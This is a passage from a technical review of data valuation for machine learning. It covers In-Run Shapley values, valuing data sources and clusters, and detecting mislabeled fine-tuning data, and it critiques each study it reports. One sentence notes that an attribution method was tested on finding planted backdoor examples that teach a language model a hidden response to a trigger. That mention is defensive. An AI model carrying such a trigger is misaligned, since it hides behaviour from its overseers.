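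Ding and colleagues also repeated the paraphrase test with DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, and about 1,000 training texts. For a validation text nearly identical to the original, the Adam formula ranked the original 3rd on average and the SGD formula ranked it 166th. For a different text on a similar topic, the average ranks were 69th and 233rd. Pruning a film-review dataset by the Adam values also beat random pruning. The SGD result is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where the same formula ranked the original first among 320,000 texts, also in a model trained with AdamW. The difference may come from the model, the training or the implementation, but neither paper establishes which.

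The best evidence on optimizers comes from a study that checked scores against the real effect of removing an example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and measured the change in the final loss. They then compared this change with two estimates of the kind that data value embeddings use, which follow an effect through all the later steps. One assumed SGD and the other AdamW, and the models trained with AdamW. These are not In-Run Data Shapley values, but they depend on the same gradients and face the same mismatch. Some of the Spearman correlations were:

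| Model and data | Step size | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

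The AdamW formula was better in all the settings tested, and it roughly doubled the correlation for the two language models. Even with this formula, the correlation was only 0.28 at the largest step size for Llama 3.2, the only model in the study that the researchers fine-tuned. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to the first-order approximation. A larger step size increases the error at each step, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run, so scores for examples used early in training are the least reliable.

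This partly answers the complaint that In-Run Data Shapley ignores later effects. Looking only one step ahead misses those effects, but it also avoids most of the accumulated error. When Deng and colleagues chose training batches by looking a few steps ahead, the results often matched or beat those from following effects to the end of the run.

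## Valuing whole datasets instead of single examples

In-run methods reduce the work by training once. Another way to reduce it is to value whole datasets, which means fewer players. When hospitals or websites supply the training data, v(S) can be the score of a model trained on everything from the sources in S, and the Shapley formula doesn't change. The number of subsets depends only on how many sources there are. Five sources have 32 subsets, ten have 1,024 and 20 have about a million. At one minute per training, computing exact values takes about half an hour for five sources, 17 hours for ten and two years for 20, so permutation sampling becomes useful again somewhere past ten. For 20 sources, sampling 500 random orders takes about a week.

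Source values are also easier to distinguish from noise. If fine-tuning raises accuracy by 40 points, the average value is 0.08 points when the data is divided into 500 examples and 8 points when it is divided into five sources. Suppose the random seed shifts every score with a standard deviation of half a point. Each source's exact value then has a standard deviation of only about 0.23 points.

### Health centers with unequal data

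In a 2019 experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued each of 22 British health centers whose patient records were in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They trained random forests to predict colon, skin and breast cancer, using between 3,180 and 12,838 patients. For colon cancer, the Nottingham center had a clearly negative value, so adding its patients to the training data made the predictions worse on average.

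Ghorbani and Zou suspect that age is the reason. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, and diagnosed patients were significantly older (p = 0.0000015). In Nottingham, the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), so training on its records could lead a model to give age too little weight.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The colon cancer set averages only about 145 patients per center, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. Nottingham also stood out among 66 values (22 centers for each of three cancers), and some value in a group that large will look unusual by chance. The choice of model matters too, since the rankings of the centers for colon cancer had correlations of only 0.33 to 0.49 across three kinds of model. Even if the negative value is real, the Nottingham records may be accurate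 but describe patients unlike those in the test set.

A group's value also depends on its size. Ghorbani and Zou split 60,000 hospital patients into 146 groups by gender, race and age, and valued each group for predicting readmission. Groups of older patients had higher values, and racial minorities had lower ones. A small group will tend to have a low total even if its records are as useful as any others, so these values are a poor guide to the worth of one patient's record unless they are divided by the number of patients in the group.

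### One model per source of preference data

Even 32 training runs take a lot of compute when each one fine-tunes a large language model. One method uses the form of the training objective to value five sources of human preference data with five runs instead of 31.

Each example in preference data has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related algorithms such as IPO train a model to favor the better answer more than a fixed reference model does. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and let

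f(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The loss on an example depends only on the difference between f for the better answer and f for the worse one. The reference model does not otherwise affect the loss, so the best f for source i, called fᵢ, is the same whichever reference training starts from. Training to the optimum multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(fᵢ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

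Now suppose that a developer trains on the sources one after another and uses each finished model as the reference for the next. Each source adds its own fᵢ, in any order. If π₀ is the starting model, the result for a set of sources S is

log π_S(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + Σ fᵢ(x, y) + a constant for each prompt

A model trained on source i alone gives fᵢ, again up to a constant for each prompt, and these constants cancel when we compare two answers. One model per source is therefore enough to score every combination of sources. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equal probability. Training on the first source alone makes A 4 times as likely as B, and training on the second alone makes it 1.5 times as likely. Training on both would make A 4 × 1.5 = 6 times as likely as B.

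This result is exact only if every stage reaches the true optimum and each source contains enough comparisons to settle the preference between any two answers. Real training meets neither condition. The data used to test the method had one pair of answers per prompt, and each stage lasted at most three epochs.

The test covered four small language models and nine sources from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. The researchers chose one combination each of three, six and nine sources and trained models on each combination in three orders. They measured how strongly each model favored the better answer on 512 held-out pairs, and repeated the training with other seeds to measure how much the results varied between seeds. Neither changing the order nor replacing the trained model with a calculated one changed the results by more than twice this seed variation.

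That is good evidence for the scores, though it covers only three of the 502 possible combinations of two or more sources. It is weaker evidence for the Shapley values, which depend on differences between scores. The researchers did not compare these values with ones computed from models fully trained on the combinations.

The formula also can't generate text, because it scores complete answers, and turning those scores into next-word probabilities would require summing over every possible continuation. Instead, the starting model writes 16 answers to each prompt, the formula selects one, and a reward model trained to predict human ratings grades it. This method gives a source no credit for teaching the model to write answers that the starting model would never have produced.

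Developers also usually mix all their data together instead of training on one source after another. On the smallest model, the two procedures differed by 1.2 to 1.4 times the seed variation and favored different answers in 1.3% to 3.0% of the pairs, so this difference matters less.

The researchers could calculate values from all 512 subsets with nine models instead of 511. Three reward models gave broadly similar results. ShareGPT and UltraChat, two sources of chatbot conversations, had clearly different values from the rest under one of them, while most of the sources from Flan, a collection of standard language tasks, had values close to zero.

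### Making groups by clustering

A single large dataset may have no natural sources, but one can create groups by clustering similar examples. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SHED*, did this for instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable responses:

1. Convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and sort the embeddings into 3,000 clusters.
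2. Choose the example nearest the center of each cluster to represent it.
3. Fine-tune the model on all 3,000 representatives, remove 60 of them, fine-tune again, and continue until none are left. Credit each representative with a sixtieth of the change in accuracy when its group leaves.
4. Do this ten times, average the credits, and give every example in a cluster the value of its representative.

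In the complexity formula of He and colleagues, the cost is

(Ck/n) × [(C + n)t/2 + T]

for C clusters, k passes and groups of n, where t is the time to train on one example and T the time to evaluate a model. With their settings, this means 500 fine-tuning runs on an average of 1,530 examples each. The training adds up to less than eight epochs of the full dataset of 99,800 examples.

The savings make the estimates less precise. Each representative shares its credit with 59 others, so the method mostly measures the effect of the others. Even if values simply added up, training had no noise, and every pass used new random groups, a rough calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.38 between the estimates after ten passes and the true values.

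He and colleagues nevertheless got good results when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, on 10,000 examples from the clusters with the highest values. The model scored 44.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 38.9% when trained on 10,000 random examples and 45.6% on the full dataset. But they had calculated the values using a tenth of the MMLU test questions, which favors their method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the valuation, the model scored 47.1% with the selected data, 45.1% with random data and 46.0% with the full dataset. They acknowledge that representatives can miss rare but important examples.

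A hierarchy of clusters can give different values to examples in the same cluster. *From Points to Coalitions* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes hierarchical contrastive data valuation (HCDV), which divides the data into large clusters, then splits these repeatedly until each holds only a few examples. HCDV estimates the Shapley values of the clusters at each level by sampling orders in which to add them. The score is the model's accuracy plus a bonus for data in which examples with different labels are far apart.

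Each cluster passes its value down to the smaller clusters inside it, in proportion to the score of a model trained on each one alone, with negative scores counted as zero. Suppose a cluster is worth 0.06 and contains two smaller ones that reach accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 alone. Ignoring the bonus, they receive 0.039 and 0.021. The second cluster gets over a third of the credit, even though an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing on a task with two equally common classes. If the large cluster were worth −0.06, the smaller cluster with the higher accuracy would get the larger penalty. Xiao and colleagues say that the smaller clusters also play a Shapley game of their own, but it is unclear from their algorithm how the results of that game combine with these shares. In the smallest clusters, they either calculate exact Shapley values or split the credit equally.

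Xiao and colleagues claim that HCDV approximately satisfies all four Shapley axioms, but they prove this only for efficiency. The total can be off by at most the sum of the sampling errors at each level, plus any error from equal splits. Even this total includes the bonus, so it is not the model's gain in accuracy. The other axioms can fail:

- **Null player.** An equal split gives a useless example as much as the others in its cluster.
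- **Symmetry.** Two interchangeable examples can have different values if they fall into different clusters.
- **Linearity.** The shares are ratios of scores, and ratios do not add up when one adds two utility functions.

The abstract reports speedups of up to 100 times and the text up to 14 times over Monte Carlo Data Shapley. The published running times show much less:

| Dataset | Monte Carlo Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | HCDV | Speedup over Monte Carlo |
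|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 3,000 examples | 1,820 s | 670 s | 340 s | 5.4 |
| Census incomes, about 49,000 | 94 min | 13 min | 21 min | 4.5 |
| Clothing images, 70,000 | 5.8 h | 1.9 h | 1.6 h | 3.6 |
| Ad clicks, 45 million | 47.5 h | 15.8 h | 12.3 h | 3.9 |

Data Banzhaf was faster than HCDV on the census data. In a separate market test with five sellers, HCDV took 3.8 minutes and the Monte Carlo method took 32.5. Xiao and colleagues report that HCDV's payments had the highest correlation, 0.94, with the sellers' leave-one-out values. Leave-one-out values are a poor reference for Shapley values, and computing those exactly for five sellers takes only 32 trainings. The payments should be shares of one total and so add up to 1, but the published ones add up to 1.10.

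### When there are thousands of sources

A simple formula can approximate the Shapley value when there are very many data owners. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) keep one owner's dataset fixed and add other owners drawn independently from one population. They assume that each dataset has a limited size and that the score is a smooth function of the average features of the pooled data.

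Suppose owner i has nᵢ examples and other owners have n̄ on average. Adding i's data to a pool of k owners moves the pool's average by roughly nᵢ/(k n̄) of the distance between the typical data and i's data. Let cᵢ be the rate at which the score rises as the average moves in that direction. The marginal contribution is then about cᵢ nᵢ/(k n̄). With N owners, every pool size has a weight of 1/N, so

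φ(i) ≈ (nᵢ / n̄) × cᵢ × [1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)] / N

For an owner with 50 examples, where the average is 25 and cᵢ = 0.1, this gives 0.010 with 100 owners and 0.0015 with 1,000.

The expected gap between this formula and the exact value shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The exact value shrinks like (log N)/N unless cᵢ is zero, so the relative error falls only like 1/log N, and going from 50 owners to 3,500 about halves that error.

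The assumption that the score depends only on average features is restrictive. It implies that doubling every dataset leaves the score unchanged, whereas real models usually improve with more data. An owner whose data match the typical mix has cᵢ = 0, and the formula's values average to zero across the whole population. The formula can therefore be used to identify which owners contribute more or less than is typical, but it leaves out the total gain from pooling their data.

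The formula's main practical use is checking estimators when exact values are infeasible to compute. Using synthetic data, Tamine and colleagues compared the formula with three estimators: permutation sampling, stratified sampling and DU-Shapley, a fast approximation designed for datasets. All three came closer to the formula as the number of owners rose from 50 to 3,500. They knew the population exactly and chose a utility function that gave the fixed owner a strong signal. With real data, one would have to estimate cᵢ, which adds an error they leave to future work. The check can expose an estimator that is badly wrong at large scale, but it can't rank two good ones because the formula has its own error.

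### What a group's value hides

A source can have a high value and still contain bad data. Suppose a source has 900 good examples that add 6 points of accuracy and 100 mislabeled ones that take away 2. Its value is about 4 points, so a buyer would keep all of it and miss the 2 points gained by deleting the errors. Clustering by meaning has a similar problem, because a right and a wrong answer to the same question probably have similar embeddings. They are likely to land in one cluster, and SHED would give them the same value. Finding the errors requires valuing single examples, at least within the sources that matter most.

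The values also depend on how the groups are drawn. In the email game, A and B are copies and C is a different scam. The total gain is 0.4 however the emails are divided among owners:

| Ownership | Values |
|---|---|
| Three separate owners | A 0.117, B 0.117, C 0.167 |
| One owner has A and B | A and B 0.250, C 0.150 |
| One owner has A and C | A and C 0.300, B 0.100 |

C is worth less when A and B have one owner, even though the emails are the same. C adds least when it comes first, and it then comes first in half of the orders instead of a third.

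Providers can gain by merging in this game, but they can often gain by splitting too. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) give the example of two providers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing separately. The Shapley value gives each provider 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts and all three pieces are necessary, each piece gets 1/3, so that provider gets 2/3. They prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley values to the reported accounts and also prevent providers from gaining by splitting. Under the Banzhaf value, splitting into two accounts gains nothing in this example, and splitting into more reduces the provider's payment.

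*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting a dataset also increases its total Shapley value on average when all the data come from one distribution and the learning curve flattens gradually. Suppose one, two and three equal batches of data raise accuracy by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. An owner with two of the three batches receives a total Shapley value of 0.225 as one seller and 0.233 as two.

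They solve this by requiring that a group's value not depend on how the other data are grouped. The only rule that meets this requirement and group versions of the four Shapley axioms is to add up the individual Data Shapley values of the group's members. The owner of A and B would then always get 0.233, and C's owner 0.167. Lee and colleagues estimate a group's total without valuing each member, by swapping an outside example for one of the group's and measuring the change in score. The number of evaluations still grows slightly faster than the number of examples, so the method loses most of the savings from having few players.

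The rule by Lee and colleagues prevents an owner from gaining by regrouping a fixed dataset, but it does not prevent gains from adding copies. Burnat and Davidson merge examples that look like copies into one player, whoever submitted them. In their synthetic tests, providers who submitted exact or near copies earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times that amount with merging. Comparing examples does not detect a provider who divides distinct examples between accounts, because no two of them look alike. Detecting this requires other evidence, such as records that link the accounts.

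## Do the values find bad data in fine-tuning?

A developer who trusts the values can check or delete the lowest-valued examples in a fine-tuning set. Most tests of this use planted errors, usually flipped labels. It is harder to tell whether low values also identify the mistakes people make, or just difficult examples.

### Why a flipped label gets a low value

In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou showed that Data Shapley found flipped labels among emails, flowers and clothing sooner than leave-one-out did. They also added white noise to 10% of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of the noisy images compared with the clean ones. These tests worked because a wrong label lowers the model's score almost whatever else is in the training set, so its average contribution is low.

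For example, suppose a training set holds five nearly identical scam emails, one of them mislabeled, and the filter classifies such emails by majority vote. The filter scores 1 if it classifies the scam correctly, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if there is a tie or no data. The mislabeled email comes first in a fifth of the orders and lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. It comes second in another fifth and lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. In the remaining orders it changes nothing, because at least two correctly labeled emails are already there. Its value is −0.2, and the other four emails get 0.175 each. All five have a leave-one-out value of zero, because removing any one leaves a correct majority.

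### Flipped labels in language models

FreeShap, which replaces fine-tuning with kernel regression, has been tested more broadly on language models. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in the same four datasets as before, two of film reviews (SST-2 and MR) and two of sentence pairs (MRPC and RTE), and checked the examples from the lowest value upward. They did this with BERT and its successor RoBERTa, making eight experiments. In seven of them, FreeShap found the flipped labels clearly earlier than influence functions, TracIn and representer points, a method that writes a model's prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. In the eighth, it did about as well as the other methods.

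All three competing methods are close relatives of leave-one-out, so the comparison mostly extends the 2019 result to larger models. Wang and colleagues attribute FreeShap's success to small subsets, where a single wrong label does more harm. Their settings gave these subsets extra influence because they truncated each pass once accuracy came within five points of the full model's. Their explanation fits Kwon and Zou's finding that rules favoring small subsets are best at finding flipped labels. The comparison omits the simpler check of listing the examples whose labels get the lowest probability from the model.

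Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. FreeShap again found the flipped labels earlier. However, the accurate way of calculating influence functions took too much computation for a model of this size, so they used a rougher one, which made influence functions a weaker baseline than they had been with BERT.

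Finding flipped labels is also an easy test, because the ranking only needs to be roughly correct. With a suitable amount of compression, Shin and colleagues' faster version of FreeShap detected wrong labels about as well as the original.

### What happens when the lowest-valued examples go

For the removal test, Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the training data at a time, retrained the model on the rest, and plotted its accuracy. When they removed the highest-valued data first, accuracy fell faster with FreeShap than with the other three methods. When they removed the lowest-valued data first, accuracy fell more slowly with FreeShap, and it rose at first on MR, MRPC and RTE, but not on SST-2. Removing the highest-valued data first gave similar results on Llama 2, with the largest difference on RTE.

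The rises suggest that these datasets contain examples that lower accuracy, even without flipped labels. But some of the gain may not carry over to new questions, because Wang and colleagues define the values by accuracy on the test set, and the removal curves also show test accuracy. They mention a separate held-out set only for a different experiment, on selecting data. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the size of the gain, as long as every method used the same test questions.

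The lowest-valued examples were not always mislabeled. In SST-2, the reviews with the lowest FreeShap values included one predicting that children who like a certain cartoon will be "in wedgie heaven", which is correctly labeled "positive". Wang and colleagues conclude that the model struggles with sarcasm, and they note that the influence function did pick out wrongly labeled reviews in this case. Deleting the reviews with the lowest FreeShap values would therefore remove correct examples of a kind the model already handles badly.

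### Does an example keep its sign?

People often keep the examples with positive values and delete those with negative ones. This is only sensible if the sign doesn't depend on which other examples happen to be in the training set. Wang and colleagues tested this by placing each of 50 examples in five different training sets drawn from the same data. They counted an example as inconsistent if any of its five signs differed from the majority. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent examples, first for Shapley values computed with FreeShap and then for leave-one-out:

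| Training examples | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 56 / 44 | 24 / 44 | 26 / 100 | 58 / 98 |
| 500 | 30 / 86 | 18 / 98 | 28 / 96 | 56 / 86 |
| 1,000 | 50 / 38 | 28 / 100 | 36 / 92 | 54 / 98 |
| 2,000 | 46 / 90 | 44 / 100 | 48 / 90 | 66 / 78 |
| 3,000 | 52 / 100 | 36 / 98 | 4 / 98 | 48 / 100 |

Shapley values were more consistent than leave-one-out in 18 of the 20 comparisons. If the signs were coin flips, 94% of the examples would be inconsistent, so leave-one-out was often no better than chance. The two exceptions are SST-2 with 300 and with 1,000 examples, where both gaps are 12 percentage points, not much more than the sampling error with 50 examples.

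The values of individual reviews show why leave-one-out does so badly. One positive review begins "it's not going to be everyone's bag of popcorn". With 2,000 training examples, its Shapley value was negative in all five sets, averaging −0.0019. Its leave-one-out value was positive in three sets and negative in two, averaging 0.00023. SST-2 has 872 validation reviews, so that average comes from a total of one extra correct prediction across the five sets. Removing a review can only change the number of correct predictions by a whole number, and here the change was a few predictions in either direction.

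Deleting examples by the sign of their Shapley value still looks risky. On MR, the share of inconsistent examples grew from 18% to 44% as the training set grew from 500 to 2,000. If every example had the same chance of getting the wrong sign in one training set, that chance would rise from about 4% to about 11%. This may again be because the values shrink while the sampling error does not. Most fine-tuning sets have more than 2,000 examples, so the problem could get worse. However, the share fell back to 36% on MR with 3,000 examples, and it fell to 4% on MRPC.

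Some of the inconsistency may not come from differences in the other training examples. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, and the 3,000 row uses the maximum size for that dataset. Five sets of that size should contain nearly the same data, unless the researchers sampled with replacement. Yet the values of 48% of the examples changed sign under Shapley, and 100% did under leave-one-out.

Consistent signs can also be wrong. The reference in this test is the majority of the method's own five signs, so a useless method that gave every example a positive value would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues also count a value of exactly zero as positive, so under leave-one-out, an example whose removal never changes a prediction counts as perfectly consistent.

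### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why Shapley values should keep their sign more often. They consider an example's expected contribution to subsets of each size, over training sets drawn from the same population. They call the example consistently helpful if this contribution is zero or more at every size, and consistently harmful if it is negative at every size. The theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that such an example's Shapley value has the wrong sign.

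It relies on Chebyshev's inequality. If a quantity has mean μ and variance σ², the probability that it lands at least |μ| away from its mean is at most σ²/μ². A value has to move at least that far to change sign. Let τₖ be the example's expected contribution to subsets of size k, and δₖ the variance of that contribution. The limits on the probability of a wrong sign are

leave-one-out: δₙ₋₁ / τₙ₋₁²

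Shapley: (average of all δₖ) / (average of all τₖ)²

The Shapley limit uses the fact that the variance of an average is never more than the average of the variances. It is the lower of the two limits assuming that contributions shrink as subsets grow, which makes the average τₖ at least as large as τₙ₋₁, and that the average variance is no larger than the variance at the largest size.

A lower limit does not imply a lower probability, because the true probability can be anywhere below either limit. Suppose the validation set has 100 reviews, so one prediction is worth one point of accuracy. An example's leave-one-out value is 0 in 99 of every 100 training sets and +1 point in the other. Its mean is 0.01 points and its variance is 0.0099, so the limit is 99, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Yet the value never has the wrong sign, because it is never negative. Suppose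 also that the example's Shapley value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 points and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its limit can be as low as 1, but the value is negative 16% of the time. Leave-one-out is therefore more reliable here, even though both of the theorem's assumptions can hold.

Wang and colleagues argue that the two limits can be compared fairly because they derived both in the same way, but a lower limit doesn't imply a lower probability. For the popcorn review, the observed means and standard deviations give a limit of about 0.09 for the Shapley value and 34 for leave-one-out. The second limit rules nothing out, since a probability can't exceed 1. The variance assumption also rests on an upper bound from Kwon and Zou, not on the variances themselves. The theorem gives a reason to expect Shapley values to be more consistent, but the evidence that they are is in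 the table.

### Pruning reviews with Adam-based values

In 2026, Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on In-Run values, which add up each example's effect over the steps of one training run. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 5,000 SST-2 reviews for five epochs and computed values with their formula for Adam. They then removed the lowest-valued reviews, the highest-valued ones or a random selection, and retrained the model. They measured its accuracy on all 872 validation reviews and averaged the results over three seeds. They repeated the experiment with SGD, using values from the SGD formula.

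| Optimizer and share removed | Lowest values removed | Random removal | Highest values removed | Gain of lowest over random, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 10% | 0.8876 | 0.8704 | 0.8555 | 15 |
| AdamW, 20% | 0.8716 | 0.8681 | 0.8612 | 3 |
| AdamW, 30% | 0.8681 | 0.8601 | 0.8498 | 7 |
| SGD, 10% | 0.8392 | 0.8131 | 0.8119 | 23 |
| SGD, 20% | 0.8228 | 0.7706 | 0.7649 | 46 |
| SGD, 30% | 0.7117 | 0.6760 | 0.6383 | 31 |

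In all six rows, removing the lowest-valued data was best and removing the highest-valued data was worst. That would be very unlikely if the values were pure noise. But the gains with AdamW are small, at 15, seven and three reviews out of 872. The accuracy of a single model on 872 reviews has a standard error of about ten reviews. Two models tested on the same reviews differ by less than that by chance, but Ding and colleagues do not give the variation between seeds, so it is hard to say how much less.

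A bigger concern is that the values may have been computed with the same 872 reviews used to measure accuracy. In-Run values need validation examples during training, and Ding and colleagues do not state which ones they used for SST-2. If they used those 872 reviews, part of the gain over random removal would disappear on new reviews.

The table also has no result for a model trained on all 5,000 reviews, so it shows that removing the lowest-valued reviews is better than removing random ones, but not that it is better than removing none. Random removal of 10% and 20% gave almost the same accuracy, so the full set would probably reach about 0.87 or slightly more. If so, removing the lowest-valued 10% would improve accuracy, but removing the lowest-valued 30% would not. In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues trained DistilGPT-2 on the full data, on data without a random 20%, and on data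 without the lowest-valued 20%. They report that validation loss was lower with value-based than with random pruning, but their text does not compare either result with the full data.

The table doesn't test whether values must match the optimizer, though Ding and colleagues take the weaker SGD results as support for that claim. SGD produced worse models whichever reviews they removed, and the values from the SGD formula improved on random removal by more than the Adam values did. Testing the claim would require using the SGD values to prune data for a model that trains with AdamW.

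### Methods without the average over orders

Several recent methods look for bad data without averaging over subsets at all. One of them needs no training and no backward pass. Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *For-Value*, run each training example and each validation example once through the pretrained model. For every token, they keep the model's last internal vector, h, and its prediction error, e. The error vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary: 1 minus the predicted probability for the correct word, and minus the predicted probability for every other word. The score of a training example is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text:

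Σ (e · e′) × (h · h′)

For-Value scores a pair of examples by the dot product of their gradients for the model's last layer. This dot product splits into two small products for the same reason the ghost technique works for In-Run values. In effect, the score is a first-order In-Run value for one step, computed before fine-tuning starts and only for the last layer.

Deng, Zeng and colleagues tested it on photographs of cats and dogs, using models that take images and text. They turned the photographs into questions and answers and flipped half of the labels. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and the recall, the share of the top-ranked examples that truly belong there:

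| Method | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters: AUC, recall | Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion parameters: AUC, recall |
|---|---|---|
| For-Value | 0.885, 0.999 | 0.995, 1.000 |
| HyperINF (influence function) | 0.770, 0.916 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| DataInf (influence function) | 0.760, 0.901 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.719, 0.760 | 0.962, 0.955 |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 0.741, 0.533 | 0.933, 0.996 |

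Of the methods tested, the gradient dot product is the closest to a Shapley method. It matches a first-order In-Run value at the last training step only, so a full In-Run calculation might do better. With the larger model, the test is too easy to separate the methods. The test is also unusual because there are two classes and half of the labels are wrong, so the labels taken together carry no information about the photographs. A method can still succeed by checking which training labels agree with the validation labels, but this depends on a clean validation set and is not much like finding a few errors in good data.

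In a second test, Deng, Zeng and colleagues damaged 40% of 5,000 medical reasoning examples by inserting or removing words. They used 5,000 clean examples for valuation and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on the best-scoring tenth. Average accuracy on five separate medical tests was 62.4% with For-Value, compared with 59.8% before fine-tuning and 58.7% to 60.3% with three gradient-based methods. For-Value took 0.8 hours and the others took 2.0 to 5.3. This is stronger evidence than their experiment on school mathematics problems, where, as they acknowledge, they used the test problems to value the data. Neither experiment includes a random selection of the same size, so the results show how the methods compare with each other but not whether any of them does better than choosing examples at random.

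Influence functions have also become practical for language models. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025) compress the gradients before comparing them. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion tokens of text, this raised throughput by up to 6,500 times and cut memory use by up to a factor of five. They report accuracy competitive with slower methods. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) use only the last layer, as For-Value does, and scale to models with 32 billion parameters. Their tests include finding planted backdoor examples, which teach a model a hidden response to a trigger.

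Scores from the last layer reward shared words, which is a weakness for text. Ran and colleagues compared the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket" with seven others. The basic last-layer score ranked an advertisement that mentioned a sleepy cat and a blanket above a paraphrase about a feline dozing on a coverlet. They corrected this by also comparing the errors in terms of word meanings. Earlier research had found that the last layer works poorly for language models, so Wang and colleagues left out last-layer methods when they tested FreeShap. Newer results suggest the opposite, but none of these studies compared FreeShap with For-Value on the same data, so it remains open which is better at finding errors.

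### Errors that people make

Random flips are easier to find than the mistakes that human labelers make on unclear examples. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) shows how much this matters for a method that does not use Shapley values. It estimates what share of a dataset's labels is wrong. These are the results for a vision model on two collections of small photographs, over five runs:

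| Labels | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 20.3% | 19.4–19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 39.4% | 28.5–29.3% |
| CIFAR-100, random flips | 19.7% | 19.2–19.3% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 41.3% | 18.9–19.5% |

The estimated error rates were almost exact when about 20% of labels were flipped at random, but the method missed more than half of the human errors in CIFAR-100. The higher rate of human errors could explain part of this gap but isn't the main reason, because the estimates were still about 56% when CIFAR-100 labels were randomly flipped at a rate of 60.4%.

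Shapley values probably suffer in the same way. Kwon and Zou's best rule had an F1 score about half as high for real labeling errors in photographs as for mostly random flips. If people mislabel an ambiguous image, similar images may be ambiguous too, and adding the image to many subsets will then improve the model almost as much with the wrong label as with the right one.

The best test on natural errors in language-model data is in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), from Google. The method avoids training by putting one record into the prompt as an example and measuring how the model's probability for another record's answer changes. Each record has 15 similar records as its neighbors. A full Shapley calculation would try every combination of neighbors in the prompt, but this method uses only the effect of adding one neighbor to an empty prompt, which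 makes it a semivalue with all the weight on the empty set. On 200 records, its rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.66 with sampled Shapley values, while two halves of the Shapley samples had a correlation of 0.73 with each other.

The first search covered HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers that people rated from 0 to 4. Among 8,433 answers with the top rating, the method flagged 344 that made the model worse at predicting similar top-rated answers. These were then paired, where possible, with similar answers that had low ratings, and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the ratings contradicted each other. It confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 pairs from answers that the method had not flagged. The errors included invented citations and wrong dates in well-written answers.

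The second search covered 160,800 pairs of answers in HH-RLHF, where people had marked the better answer in each pair. The score that worked for HelpSteer2 failed here. Of the records that helped their neighbors most, 18.0% were at fault, as were 19.2% of those that helped least, compared with 19.7% of random records. A score that measures how the neighbors change the probability of the record's own label did work. Among the 8,485 most extreme records on this score, 32.4% were at fault, compared with 14.9% of a random sample. This score is not a data value in the usual sense, because it measures whether a record agrees with others rather than what it contributes to them, as the failed score does. It is closer to simply checking whether a label is probable under the model.

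These figures depend on the judge. Three language models agreed on only 48% of the disputed pairs in the HH-RLHF test set, mostly because some were stricter than others, and no people checked the results. By the judge's count, about two thirds of the flagged HH-RLHF records were fine. Deleting them all would remove about twice as many good records as bad ones, so a low or unusual score is better used as a reason to check a record than to remove it.

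Song and colleagues did try deletion, though, and the retrained model improved a little. The model picked the better answer in 68.45% of test pairs after training on the original data, 68.79% after they deleted the flagged records without using a judge, and 68.96% after they corrected the confirmed errors. The gain from correction over the original data is about 44 pairs out of 8,535. They exempted the 1.5% of prompts with the fewest close neighbors, since a rare but correct record has no similar records to support it. The abstract also reports a gain of 3.1 to 3.5 points on test pairs whose labels they had corrected, but the 3.5-point gain is only five pairs out of 142.

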